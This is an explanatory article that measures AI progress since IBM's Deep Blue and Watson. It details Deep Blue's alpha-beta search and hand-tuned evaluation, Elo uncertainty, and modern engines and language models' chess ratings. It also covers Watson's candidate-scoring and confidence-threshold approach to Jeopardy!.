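# AI progress since Deep Blue and Watson: how much there has been and how it is measured

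## What were the two milestones, and what came after them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that take thought when people do them, such as playing a game well, understanding a sentence or proving a theorem. Its progress is hard to measure because the machines have changed in kind as well as in quality, and a test designed for one generation often makes no sense for the next. Two public contests serve as reference points because they have dates and exact scores, and today's systems can attempt the same games. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and in 2011 another IBM machine, Watson, beat the two best players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

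### The two contests

Garry Kasparov, the reigning chess champion, first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game but won the match 4–2. The rematch, also six games, ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in New York. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last to take the match 3.5 to 2.5 (a win counts one point, a draw half). No computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under tournament conditions. Murray Campbell, the AI expert on the IBM team, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a draw was the most likely result and still expected one going into the final game. Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM declined. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer pointed out in Wagner (2017), *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own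 games*, that these were exhibition games, so Kasparov's title was never at stake. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence about which side was stronger, but it does put Deep Blue at or near the top level of human chess.

*Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue, race to press a buzzer, and lose money if they answer wrongly. Watson, which was not connected to the internet, played two games against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter that aired over three days in February 2011. It finished with $77,147, more than the combined total of Jennings ($24,000) and Rutter ($21,600). Its best-known mistake came on a clue about a city's two airports in the category "US Cities". The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks indicating its low confidence, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

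### Why these two games

Computer scientists had used chess as a benchmark for decades. Hundreds of millions of people play it, Campbell told Scientific American, and they associate it with strategy, foresight and logic. When IBM hired him and his fellow students from Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, the company wanted to know whether the best players had some quality that computers would be unable to match for the foreseeable future. His group thought matching them would take a few years; other researchers thought it would take decades. Campbell estimated that a player has about 40 possible moves at each turn, so looking three moves ahead for each side involves 40 to the sixth power, or about four billion, lines of play. People consider only a handful of these, whereas Deep Blue searched more than 100 million positions a second.

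A quiz is hard for different reasons than chess, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. A *Jeopardy!* clue can be about any subject and may depend on a pun. IBM had been looking for a successor to the chess match when David Ferrucci, one of its computer scientists, proposed *Jeopardy!* in 2006. Eric Brown, who worked on Watson, told Wagner that the show appealed because the public could follow it and because it required a machine to interpret language, find an answer and judge how far to trust that answer.

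Both games also had human champions, so people could test a machine against the best player without having to define intelligence. Schaeffer similarly defended games as a simple, controlled setting for ideas that researchers could later apply to larger problems. He recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had called computer chess the fruit fly of the field.

Beating a human champion is a flawed measure of machine intelligence, however. A person who plays chess at Kasparov's level can also hold a conversation, read a contract and learn a new card game in an evening. These abilities come together in people, so great skill at chess is good evidence that a person has a capable mind. Deep Blue could play chess but could do none of the other things. IBM quotes Ferrucci as saying that the goal with Watson was not to model the human brain, and that the machine need not handle language the way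 people do.

### From written knowledge to learned knowledge

People supplied most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, picked openings for it, played practice games against it and helped the engineers identify its mistakes. Campbell said that the methods then available for game programs to learn on their own were too primitive to help much. Watson was partly hand-built and partly trained. A team of more than two dozen spent five years assembling it from hundreds of separate algorithms, but it drew its facts from a large store of text (Wikipedia, encyclopedias, novels, plays) and used data to learn how to answer questions.

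Later systems learn nearly everything from data, and nearly all of them are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and they are set by training. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The network may come to follow rules about chess openings or English grammar because doing so reduces the error, without anyone writing those rules into the program.

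All this takes a great deal of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each small piece of text it reads or writes, a standard network needs roughly two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a network with 175 billion parameters uses about 350 billion FLOP on each piece. The total FLOP used in training measures how much computation went into a system, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. The need for so much arithmetic is part of the reason the change came so late. Campbell told Scientific American that around 1990 computers could not support large networks and the necessary quantity of data did not exist, and he doubted that anyone then had a clear idea how much a large data set would help.

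A large language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes the first stage as a guessing game in which the model is given the start of a sentence or a line of code and has to guess the next word. Text covers many subjects, so guessing well requires some knowledge of them, such as chemistry when the text is a chemistry textbook. According to Parekh's summary of an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company's models gained new abilities as they got better at this prediction, first fluent conversation and later useful programming, but nobody knew in advance when these would appear. Pachocki himself adds that how well a model predicts text does not correspond directly to any one task.

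Two more kinds of system, reasoning models and AI agents, build on the language model. Engineers train a reasoning model to write out long intermediate work before it answers, as a student does on scratch paper. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal in many steps, checking the result of each step before it takes the next. Shivam's *AI in 2026* gives the example of a chatbot that can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the passenger approves.

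Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare such systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Agents' Last Exam, for instance, consists of professional jobs that take several steps. Benchmarks serve the same purpose as the human champions did in 1997 and 2011, but many systems can take the same test and receive a graded score.

### The main steps from 2012 to 2026

- 2012: AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, with a neural network that ran on two graphics processors. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the pictures, against about 26% for the runner-up.
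- 2016: AlphaGo. A program from Google's laboratory DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It still searched through possible moves, as Deep Blue had, but neural networks that had learned from human games and from play against itself told it where to look.
- 2017: the transformer. Researchers at Google published a design for neural networks that weighs each word of a passage against the others and handles them in parallel, which made training on very large amounts of text practical. Later language models mostly use it.
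- 2020: GPT-3. OpenAI's language model had 175 billion parameters and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training.
- 2022: ChatGPT. In November OpenAI put a language model behind a simple chat window and opened it to the public.
- 2024: reasoning models. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September. It did better on mathematics and programming problems the longer it worked before answering.
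- 2025: coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could read a collection of program files, change them and run the tests.
- 2026: agents that work for days, and in large numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which one model coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days, and they produced a working prototype of an operating system.

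The last entry needs some caution because the account comes from the company that sells the model, and a prototype that starts up and shows a login screen may be far from one people could rely on. Another of the company's claims is easier to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal mathematics in 30 hours. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so anyone with the files could confirm the result. The proof already existed, though, so the model was translating it and filling in details rather than discovering it.

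### The leading models in December 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. At the start of December 2026, the main ones open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

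Which of them is best depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, but that was before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Parekh puts the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic level at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. On AutomationBench, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%, according to figures that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* takes from Anthropic's own table.

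The frontier also includes some models that are not publicly available. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. According to OpenAI's own measurements, an unreleased OpenAI model predicts text better than any model the company sells.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

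"How much has AI progressed since Deep Blue?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need different evidence.

One measure of progress is how much better machines have become at the same task. The two contests are most useful here, because one can compare a modern chess program with Deep Blue, or a language model with Watson, on the same game.

Progress can also mean that a single machine can do more tasks. A machine can get better at one task without learning any others, as Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook did. Chinook won a world championship between people and machines in 1994, and in 2007 Schaeffer's team solved the game, so Chinook can now win or draw against any opponent. Its results can't improve any further, but it still plays only checkers. People who speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly mean breadth along with a high level of skill, but they disagree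 about how much of either is enough. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide for themselves (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

The third is how fast skill or breadth has changed, which can't be measured with a list of achievements. Measuring speed requires two measurements on the same scale and the time between them, and showing that progress has become faster requires at least three. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. We can calculate a speed from this for one short interval on one benchmark, but we can't tell whether there was more or less progress in the previous eleven weeks.

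Public statements often mix the question of what machines can newly do with the question of how fast they are improving. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress had accelerated during the year and pointed out that models had begun to build whole applications and tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. These examples of new abilities would support a claim about acceleration only if they were compared with a similar count for 2025 and earlier years.

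## How did Deep Blue win, and how strong are machines at chess now?

Deep Blue examined an enormous number of possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions with rules that people had mostly written and tuned by hand. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, attributed its victory to several factors in *Deep Blue* (2001), including the speed of its search, its habit of following some lines much further than others, and its complicated method of judging positions.

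### How the search worked

Chess programs treat a game as a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move as a branch to a new position. Programmers measure depth in half-moves, or ply, so one move by each player makes two ply. No computer can follow all the branches to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and gives each position it has reached a score, positive if it favours the program and negative if it favours the opponent. It then works back to the root, choosing the branch with the highest score at its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the one with the lowest.

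Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has two possible moves and the opponent has two replies to each:

```
Program to move
├── Move A
│     ├── reply 1:  +2
│     └── reply 2:  +5
└── Move B
      ├── reply 1:  -1
      └── reply 2:  (skipped)
```

The opponent would answer move A with reply 1, so A is worth +2. Move B is worth at most −1, because the opponent can choose a reply that scores −1. Once the program finds that reply, it skips the remaining one, which can't make B better than A. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and it finds a move as good as the full search would.

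The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with move B here, it would have had to score all four positions. If it tried the best move first at every point, alpha-beta would need to examine only about 128,000 of the four billion lines that Campbell counted at six ply, or twice the square root of the total. No program can identify the best move in advance, but a sensible guess still avoids much of the search. Deep Blue's chips therefore generated captures first, starting with the least valuable pieces taking the most valuable ones.

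Stopping a search at a fixed depth causes errors. If the search ends just after a queen takes a pawn, the program counts the extra pawn and misses that the queen can be captured on the next move. The usual remedy, called quiescence search, is to keep searching captures and some checks until the position is calm. Deep Blue did this, but its makers wanted to go further. Deep Thought, one of their earlier machines, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, and it was clear to them that Valvo had calculated significantly deeper.

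Their solution was a system of credits. A forcing move, such as a threat of checkmate, and the one good reply to it together earned credit in steps of a quarter of a ply. One such pair rarely matters, so the credit had to build up along a line of play. Once it passed two ply, the program converted the excess into extra depth, searching one ply deeper for a credit of 2.5 and two ply deeper for a credit of 3.25. Deep Blue counted each player's credits separately, because in a line where both sides have only one good move at each turn, a shared total would have grown with every move and the search would never have finished. To find threats, the program let one side skip its turn and checked whether that side quickly lost.

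In three minutes, Deep Blue searched to an average depth of 12.2 ply, or about six moves by each player, skipping only moves that alpha-beta pruning showed could not change the result. It searched forcing lines much deeper. Its makers tried two positions from the 1997 match on a smaller version of the machine and estimated that the longest lines reached about 40 ply. In their own tests, extending these lines typically reduced the search depth everywhere else by about two ply.

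### Three layers of hardware

The search ran on an IBM computer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, 480 in all. One processor searched the first few levels of the tree and sent the resulting positions to the other 29. These searched a few levels more and passed their own final positions to the chips, which searched the last four or five levels and did the quiescence search. The upper levels ran in ordinary software, so the team could program the elaborate credit system there and store positions that the search had already met. The chips were far faster, but their logic was fixed in silicon and they had no store of earlier positions.

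A single chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so Deep Blue's 480 chips had a theoretical capacity of about a billion. The machine ran far slower than this because some branches took much longer to search than others, which left chips idle, and because the master processor was a bottleneck. Campbell and colleagues recorded an average of about 100 million positions a second in positions full of threats and about 200 million, the figure usually quoted, in quiet ones. Over all the searches of the 1997 match that lasted longer than a minute, the average was 126 million, with a sustained peak of 330 million. The team estimated the efficiency of the full machine at about 8% in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. They knew they could improve this but decided to work on something else.

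### How Deep Blue judged a position

They worked on the evaluation function, the part that gives a position its score. After losing to Kasparov in 1996 they decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch designing and tuning a new evaluation. The number of chess patterns that the chips could recognise rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Each pattern had a value, and the score of a position was essentially the sum of the values of all the patterns in it:

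score = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …

Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece standing on a particular square. "Rooks on files" was one of the more complicated groups. A file is a column of the board, and a rook is most useful on a file where no pawn stands in its way. For each file and each colour, the chip checked five things:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities);
- how well the enemy blocked the file or guarded its pawn or the far end (4);
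- whether one of the player's own pawns stood there (2);
- how many of the player's rooks on the file were not stuck behind their own pawns (3);
- how close the file was to the centre (4).

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and the chip looked up the right one in a table. Each entry held a basic value and two settings that increased the pressure on the enemy king if the file was next to it. The program then scaled the king-safety part by the number of pieces left, because an exposed king matters less in an endgame. As an exception, a rook behind a pawn that might soon open the file by capturing an enemy pawn got about half the value of a rook on an unblocked file. The makers wrote that this detail was critical in the second game of the match.

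People set nearly all of these values, but the team also used two automatic tools. One looked for patterns whose values seemed to make little difference, which the team took as a sign that those patterns needed better definitions. The other compared the program's choices with expert play. It showed that the values for the pawns sheltering a king were too low, so the team raised them before the match.

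Deep Blue also had stored knowledge for the start and end of a game. Its hand-made opening book covered about 4,000 positions. Outside the book, it used a summary of 700,000 games by strong players and gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to the moves they had favoured. For the endgame, it had tables covering every position with five or fewer pieces. None of this seems to have decided the match. The openings the team had prepared specially for Kasparov never came up, and only one game approached an ending that needed the tables.

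### What six games can show

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score per game. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating Q, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400)).

A player should score 0.5 points per game on average against an equally rated opponent, 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower, and 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. The formula can also be reversed, so a player who scores a fraction S of the available points performed 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)) rating points above the opponent. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.583, which makes S/(1 − S) equal to 1.4. The logarithm of 1.4 is 0.146, so Deep Blue performed about 58 rating points above Kasparov. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* gives Kasparov's rating in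 his prime as about 2800, which would make Deep Blue's performance about 2860.

That number is very uncertain. The usual formula for the error of an Elo estimate gives a 95% margin of about 280 points either way after six games with this score. The formula treats every game as a win or a loss, and allowing for the three draws reduces the margin to a little over 200 points. The result is therefore consistent with a machine well below Kasparov's strength or far above it. If two equally strong players drew half their games, one of them, chosen in advance, would score 3.5 or more in about 39% of six-game matches.

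The full 1997 machine has no other public record against strong players. A smaller version with 24 chips beat two grandmasters that year, each by 1.5 to 0.5. During preparation for the 1996 match, an earlier small version beat one grandmaster, drew with another, and lost both its games to Joel Benjamin, whom the team then hired as an adviser.

Kasparov complained that IBM had not given him the machine's recent games to study, whereas its team could study all of his. After the second game, he also suggested that a person had helped the machine, because around moves 36 and 37 Deep Blue had passed up a chance to win pawns with its queen and strengthened its control of the position instead. He thought a strong human would do this but a computer wouldn't. He asked to see the machine's logs. IBM denied that anyone had intervened during play, said that its staff had changed the program only between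 games, as the rules allowed, and later published the logs on the web.

Nobody has produced evidence of cheating, and Deep Blue's design could explain its patient play. Its evaluation gave credit for a rook behind a pawn that might later open a file, and the position before move 37 is one of two in which its makers estimated that it searched lines of nearly 40 ply. They also noted that small differences in timing changed how work was divided among the processors, so the search did not always run the same way twice. Failure to repeat a disputed move in a later test would therefore not have been evidence of cheating. Analysts concluded soon after the second game that Kasparov had probably resigned in a position he could have drawn. A draw would have left the match tied if the other results had stayed the same.

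### Engines since 1997

After Deep Blue, the contest between people and machines did not stay close for long. *Chess & Artificial Intelligence*, an online history, records a 3–3 draw between Kasparov and the program Deep Junior. It dates the last major match to 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz and overlooked a checkmate in one move. By 2015 the best humans had little chance against an engine on a smartphone, according to MIT Technology Review's *Best of 2015* (2015).

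Up to that point the leading engines still resembled Deep Blue. They searched with alpha-beta and used evaluations designed by people, though they had become much better at dropping unpromising moves early. Deep Blue's makers had left out most such pruning because they didn't think the evidence for it was strong enough, but by 2001 they conceded that it might have improved their search significantly.

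The larger change came in 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its programmers gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It played against itself, and a neural network learned from those games to judge positions and suggest moves. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional engines, while searching about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected to the settings Stockfish had to use in that first match, but chess programmers adopted AlphaZero's method. Volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its evaluation. The network eventually replaced the hand-written evaluation rules, but Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search.

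Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, but the gap is hard to measure in rating points. *Deep Research Report* (2026) gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3653 in March 2026 on CCRL 40/15, a list that volunteers compile from games between engines. Chessdom has reported Stockfish passing 3700. Elo ratings are comparable only among players linked by games against each other or against common opponents. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people on their games against other people, while engine lists rate programs on games against other programs under fixed conditions. The chess websites Lichess and chess.com have their own scales. Comparing Deep Blue's 2860 with Stockfish's 3653 is therefore only a rough guide, since the two numbers come from different scales. On a single scale, a gap of almost 800 points would mean that Deep Blue could expect to score one point in every hundred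 games.

### Better computers or better programs?

Computing speed alone had never guaranteed good chess. In 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue lost a decisive game to Fritz, a program on an ordinary Pentium 90 personal computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveiled its Deep Blue chess supercomputer prototype 30 years ago today*. Running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones can show how much of the later progress came from software.

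Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested how much better software and faster hardware each improved computer chess. Tom's Hardware reports that he ran Crafty, a 1996 chess program, on a 1995-era computer with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor and 64 MB of memory. It rated 2,400 with ten seconds a move. He then adapted Stockfish to the old processor, and after several rounds of tuning it reached 3,100 with the same time per move. Better software therefore added about 700 points on the same computer. Crafty rated 2,600 on a modern Ryzen 7 processor. The gain from hardware was 200 points if Crafty again had ten seconds a move, or 600 if it had only one second, since it had rated 2,000 at that speed on the old computer.

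On these figures, software contributed more than hardware, at least for a personal computer. The article does not say which rating scale Carlini used, so its claim that his old PC would beat Kasparov nine times out of ten is doubtful, but the differences between the programs are more reliable. A bigger problem is that modern software depends heavily on modern hardware. A current engine can run on a PC from 1995, but its developers needed fast computers to train its network and test each small change over thousands of games.

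Faster hardware has greatly increased the speed at which chess programs search. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* collected figures for one version of an engine, Stockfish 8, on processors from different years. The engine searched about 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 71 million on an AMD processor from 2021, more than 11,000 times as many. A single desktop processor therefore reached over half of Deep Blue's average speed while running a much better program. The same tests showed that playing strength does not rise in a straight line with computation, so the number of Elo points gained from faster hardware depends on the program and its starting speed.

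### Language models at chess

These engines only play chess. Language models are usually trained on a lot of text about chess, including the records of many games, but their makers did not build them to play it. How well a language model plays in a test depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether language models could finish a game against an opponent that picked its moves at random. On each turn, a model could request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move, but it had no record of the game so far. It lost if it failed to produce a valid action three times in a row or used up ten exchanges without moving. Each model played 30 games. On average, 29 ordinary language models won 0.7% of their games and lost 72% because they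 failed to follow these instructions. Fifteen reasoning models won 45%, and OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting won every game.

The researchers then matched some of the better models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. They kept the engine's rating at each level fixed and used the Elo formula to find the rating at which a model's expected score equaled its actual score. The strongest model they rated this way, o3 at its low setting, scored about 758 on a scale tied to chess.com, slightly above the site's average player and far below any master. *ChessArena* (2026) reported similarly poor results for 13 models in more than 800 games. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs.

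Newer models do much better. In Google's Kaggle Game Arena, language models play chess against one another. According to Chessdom, o3 won the first event, a 2025 exhibition tournament in which the models received only text and had no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top two places, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Google both runs the contest and makes the two leading models, though anyone can inspect a chess game. A more basic limitation for comparison with Deep Blue is that the models play only one another, so their ratings have no link to those of human players.

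The public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* provides such a link by including engines of known strength. In mid-November 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, its highest-rated language model was Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, with 2243 from only 13 games (95% interval 2038 to 2449). GPT-6 Astra had 1996 after 61 games, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1867 after 11. The leaderboard converts Gemini's rating to about 2132 on the FIDE scale and GPT-6 Astra's to about 1763, so the gap between Lichess and FIDE ratings varies with rating level.

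The list also includes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that does no reasoning before it moves. It rates 1643, above GPT-5 at 1085 and the original GPT-4 at 6. For about two years, models that were much better at almost everything else were worse at chess, so one can't infer a model's chess strength from its general ability.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested three of the same models at the same "high" reasoning setting, with 32 games each against eight engine opponents. Their ratings are also on a Lichess scale, but they differ from those of the leaderboard, in two cases by a great deal:

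| Model (high setting) | Bhaskar and colleagues | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 735 |

The samples are small, partly because a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15, but chance can hardly explain a difference of over 1,000 points. Lichess's separate scales for fast and slow games probably can't explain it either. The most likely cause is the harness, so any rating for a language model should come with a description of how the testers asked it to play.

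The three Princeton researchers built QUEEN to play chess well and explain its moves. It reached a rating of 2697, which is 626 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 496 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median Lichess rating of a grandmaster is close to that, at 2730. QUEEN has only about 4 billion parameters. A network from Leela Chess Zero processes the board position, and extra layers carry that network's internal signals into a small language model, so QUEEN is not a language model that learned chess by itself.

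The researchers first trained those layers on simple questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. Next they trained QUEEN on several thousand explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought its rating to 1782. Then, in each of seven rounds, QUEEN analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model combined the analyses into one explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to remove the bad moves and trained QUEEN on what remained. Its rating rose by 915 points in all.

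The researchers also tested the early version without the Leela network, giving it a written list of the pieces instead. It lost all 32 games, and they put its rating at 514, though losing every game can't determine a rating and shows only that the player was much weaker than its opponents. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) used this figure to argue that the chess skill comes from the Leela network, which rates 2987 by itself. That is broadly right, but the 514 should be compared with the 1782 that the early version scored with Leela, since the researchers never put the model without Leela through the later rounds.

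In 1,000 positions where at least five moves were about equally good, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time, so it does not simply copy Leela. It is better seen as a way to put an engine's knowledge into words, though its explanations still contain mistakes. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas, compared with 3.61 for Sol's own explanations.

No general-purpose model without an engine appears to play at Deep Blue's level yet. The best estimate for one is Gemini 4 Carbon's 2132 on the FIDE scale, about 700 points below Deep Blue's performance in 1997. With a gap that large, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker side would score less than 2% of the points. Both estimates are rough, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to close the gap. Even the top of Gemini's interval, 2449, is about 200 points below the bottom of Deep Blue's,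 and any correction for the higher ratings on the Lichess scale would widen that difference.

A language model can play stronger chess if it is allowed to use tools. An agent with command-line access could run Stockfish, so tests of a model's own chess ability forbid this. Models can also help write chess engines. Claude did much of the programming when Carlini added modern features to Crafty and fitted Stockfish into the memory of a 1995 PC. The Crafty that Claude helped modify reached a rating of 3,000 on that PC, although Claude's own play is far below Deep Blue's level.

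## How did Watson win, and how would a current model do at Jeopardy!?

Watson found many possible answers to each clue, collected evidence for each one, and pressed the buzzer only when its trained confidence estimate was high enough. A fast buzzer and careful betting also helped it win. Current language models answer far more *Jeopardy!* clues correctly than Watson did, though nobody built them for the game. Watson had to decide on every clue whether to answer, and some leading models are still poor at staying silent when they don't have the right answer.

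### One clue from start to finish

Jeopardy! clues were too varied for Watson to rely on a simple database of facts. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that a sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different words for the kind of answer required, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common words covered less than half of the clues. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, so it had to find almost all its answers in ordinary text.

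One of the paper's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson first parsed the grammar and looked for the focus, the part of the clue that the answer should replace. Here the focus is "He", because replacing it with the right name produces a true statement. Watson also checked whether the clue was a pun or puzzle and whether it needed splitting up. For example, to identify the farthest north of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States, Watson had to find the four (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) before it could compare their positions.

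Next, several search programs went through Watson's store of text. Watson took names and titles from the results as candidate answers, usually several hundred. The team tuned this step until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Watson had almost no chance on the other 15%, because the later steps could only choose among the candidates already found.

A filter then picked out roughly 100 candidates for closer study, using fast tests such as whether the candidate was the right kind of thing. For each one, Watson searched its texts again with the candidate added to the words of the clue. With "Nixon" added, it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

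More than 50 programs scored this evidence. One counted the words that the sentence shared with the clue, giving more weight to rare words. Another looked for the longest similar stretches of text, such as the date. Both gave Ford almost the same score as Nixon, because the sentence contains both names. A third program compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence. It matched the person pardoned in the clue to Nixon in the sentence, so Ford scored lower. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two best candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and it could reject Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

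Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. The team ran Watson on past clues with known answers, and a learning program worked out how much each score should count for each type of clue. For most of Deep Blue's chess patterns, people had set the weights by hand. Watson used the weighted scores to rank the candidates and estimate the probability that its top answer was right, called its confidence.

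Watson buzzed if its confidence exceeded a threshold. It raised this threshold when it was ahead and lowered it when it was behind and needed to take risks, according to *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report on a talk by David Ferrucci.

An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. Watson could score candidate answers independently, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores and reduced the time to between three and five seconds. Two hours divided by 2,500 is 2.9 seconds, so Watson wasted little of its hardware, whereas Deep Blue's chips were idle most of the time. Watson could also work while the host read the clue aloud, which took about three seconds on average.

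### Precision and percent answered

A contestant in *Jeopardy!* doesn't have to attempt every clue, so IBM used two measures of performance:

precision = correct answers / clues attempted

percent answered = clues attempted / all clues

Raising the confidence threshold usually increases precision and lowers the percentage of clues answered. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrated this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of clues right if they answered all of them. The first system's confidence scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, so if it attempts only the 50% of clues with the highest scores, its precision is 80%. The second system's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its precision stays at 40% however few clues it attempts.

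The scoring of the game makes this ability valuable. A right answer to a clue worth V dollars adds V to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts V. If the probability of being right is c, the expected gain from an attempt is

cV − (1 − c)V = (2c − 1)V

This is positive only when c is above 50%. The best threshold in a real game also depends on the scores and the opponents, but a player who often buzzes at 30% confidence will lose money.

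IBM started far from the level it needed to win. PIQUANT, a question-answering system that four people at IBM had developed over six years, was among the best of its time on simpler questions. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of 500 clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it got only 47% right.

| Player | Percent answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
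| PIQUANT, 2007 | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winner of a game | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 74 winning games in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

Watson improved through many small changes. Over three years, the team ran more than 5,500 experiments, each using about 2,000 processor hours, and tested the system on clues it had not seen in training.

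The table makes Watson look better than it was in 2010, because the human figures include only clues the player won on the buzzer, while Watson's come from tests without opponents. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) estimates from game records how often people try to buzz, whether or not they succeed. Average contestants try on 61% of clues and are right 87% of the time, while the ten best players in the records try on 85.5% and are right 91.5% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all clues that a player would both attempt and get right. Watson's share in 2010 was 60%, higher than the 53% for average contestants but lower than the roughly 78% for the top ten.

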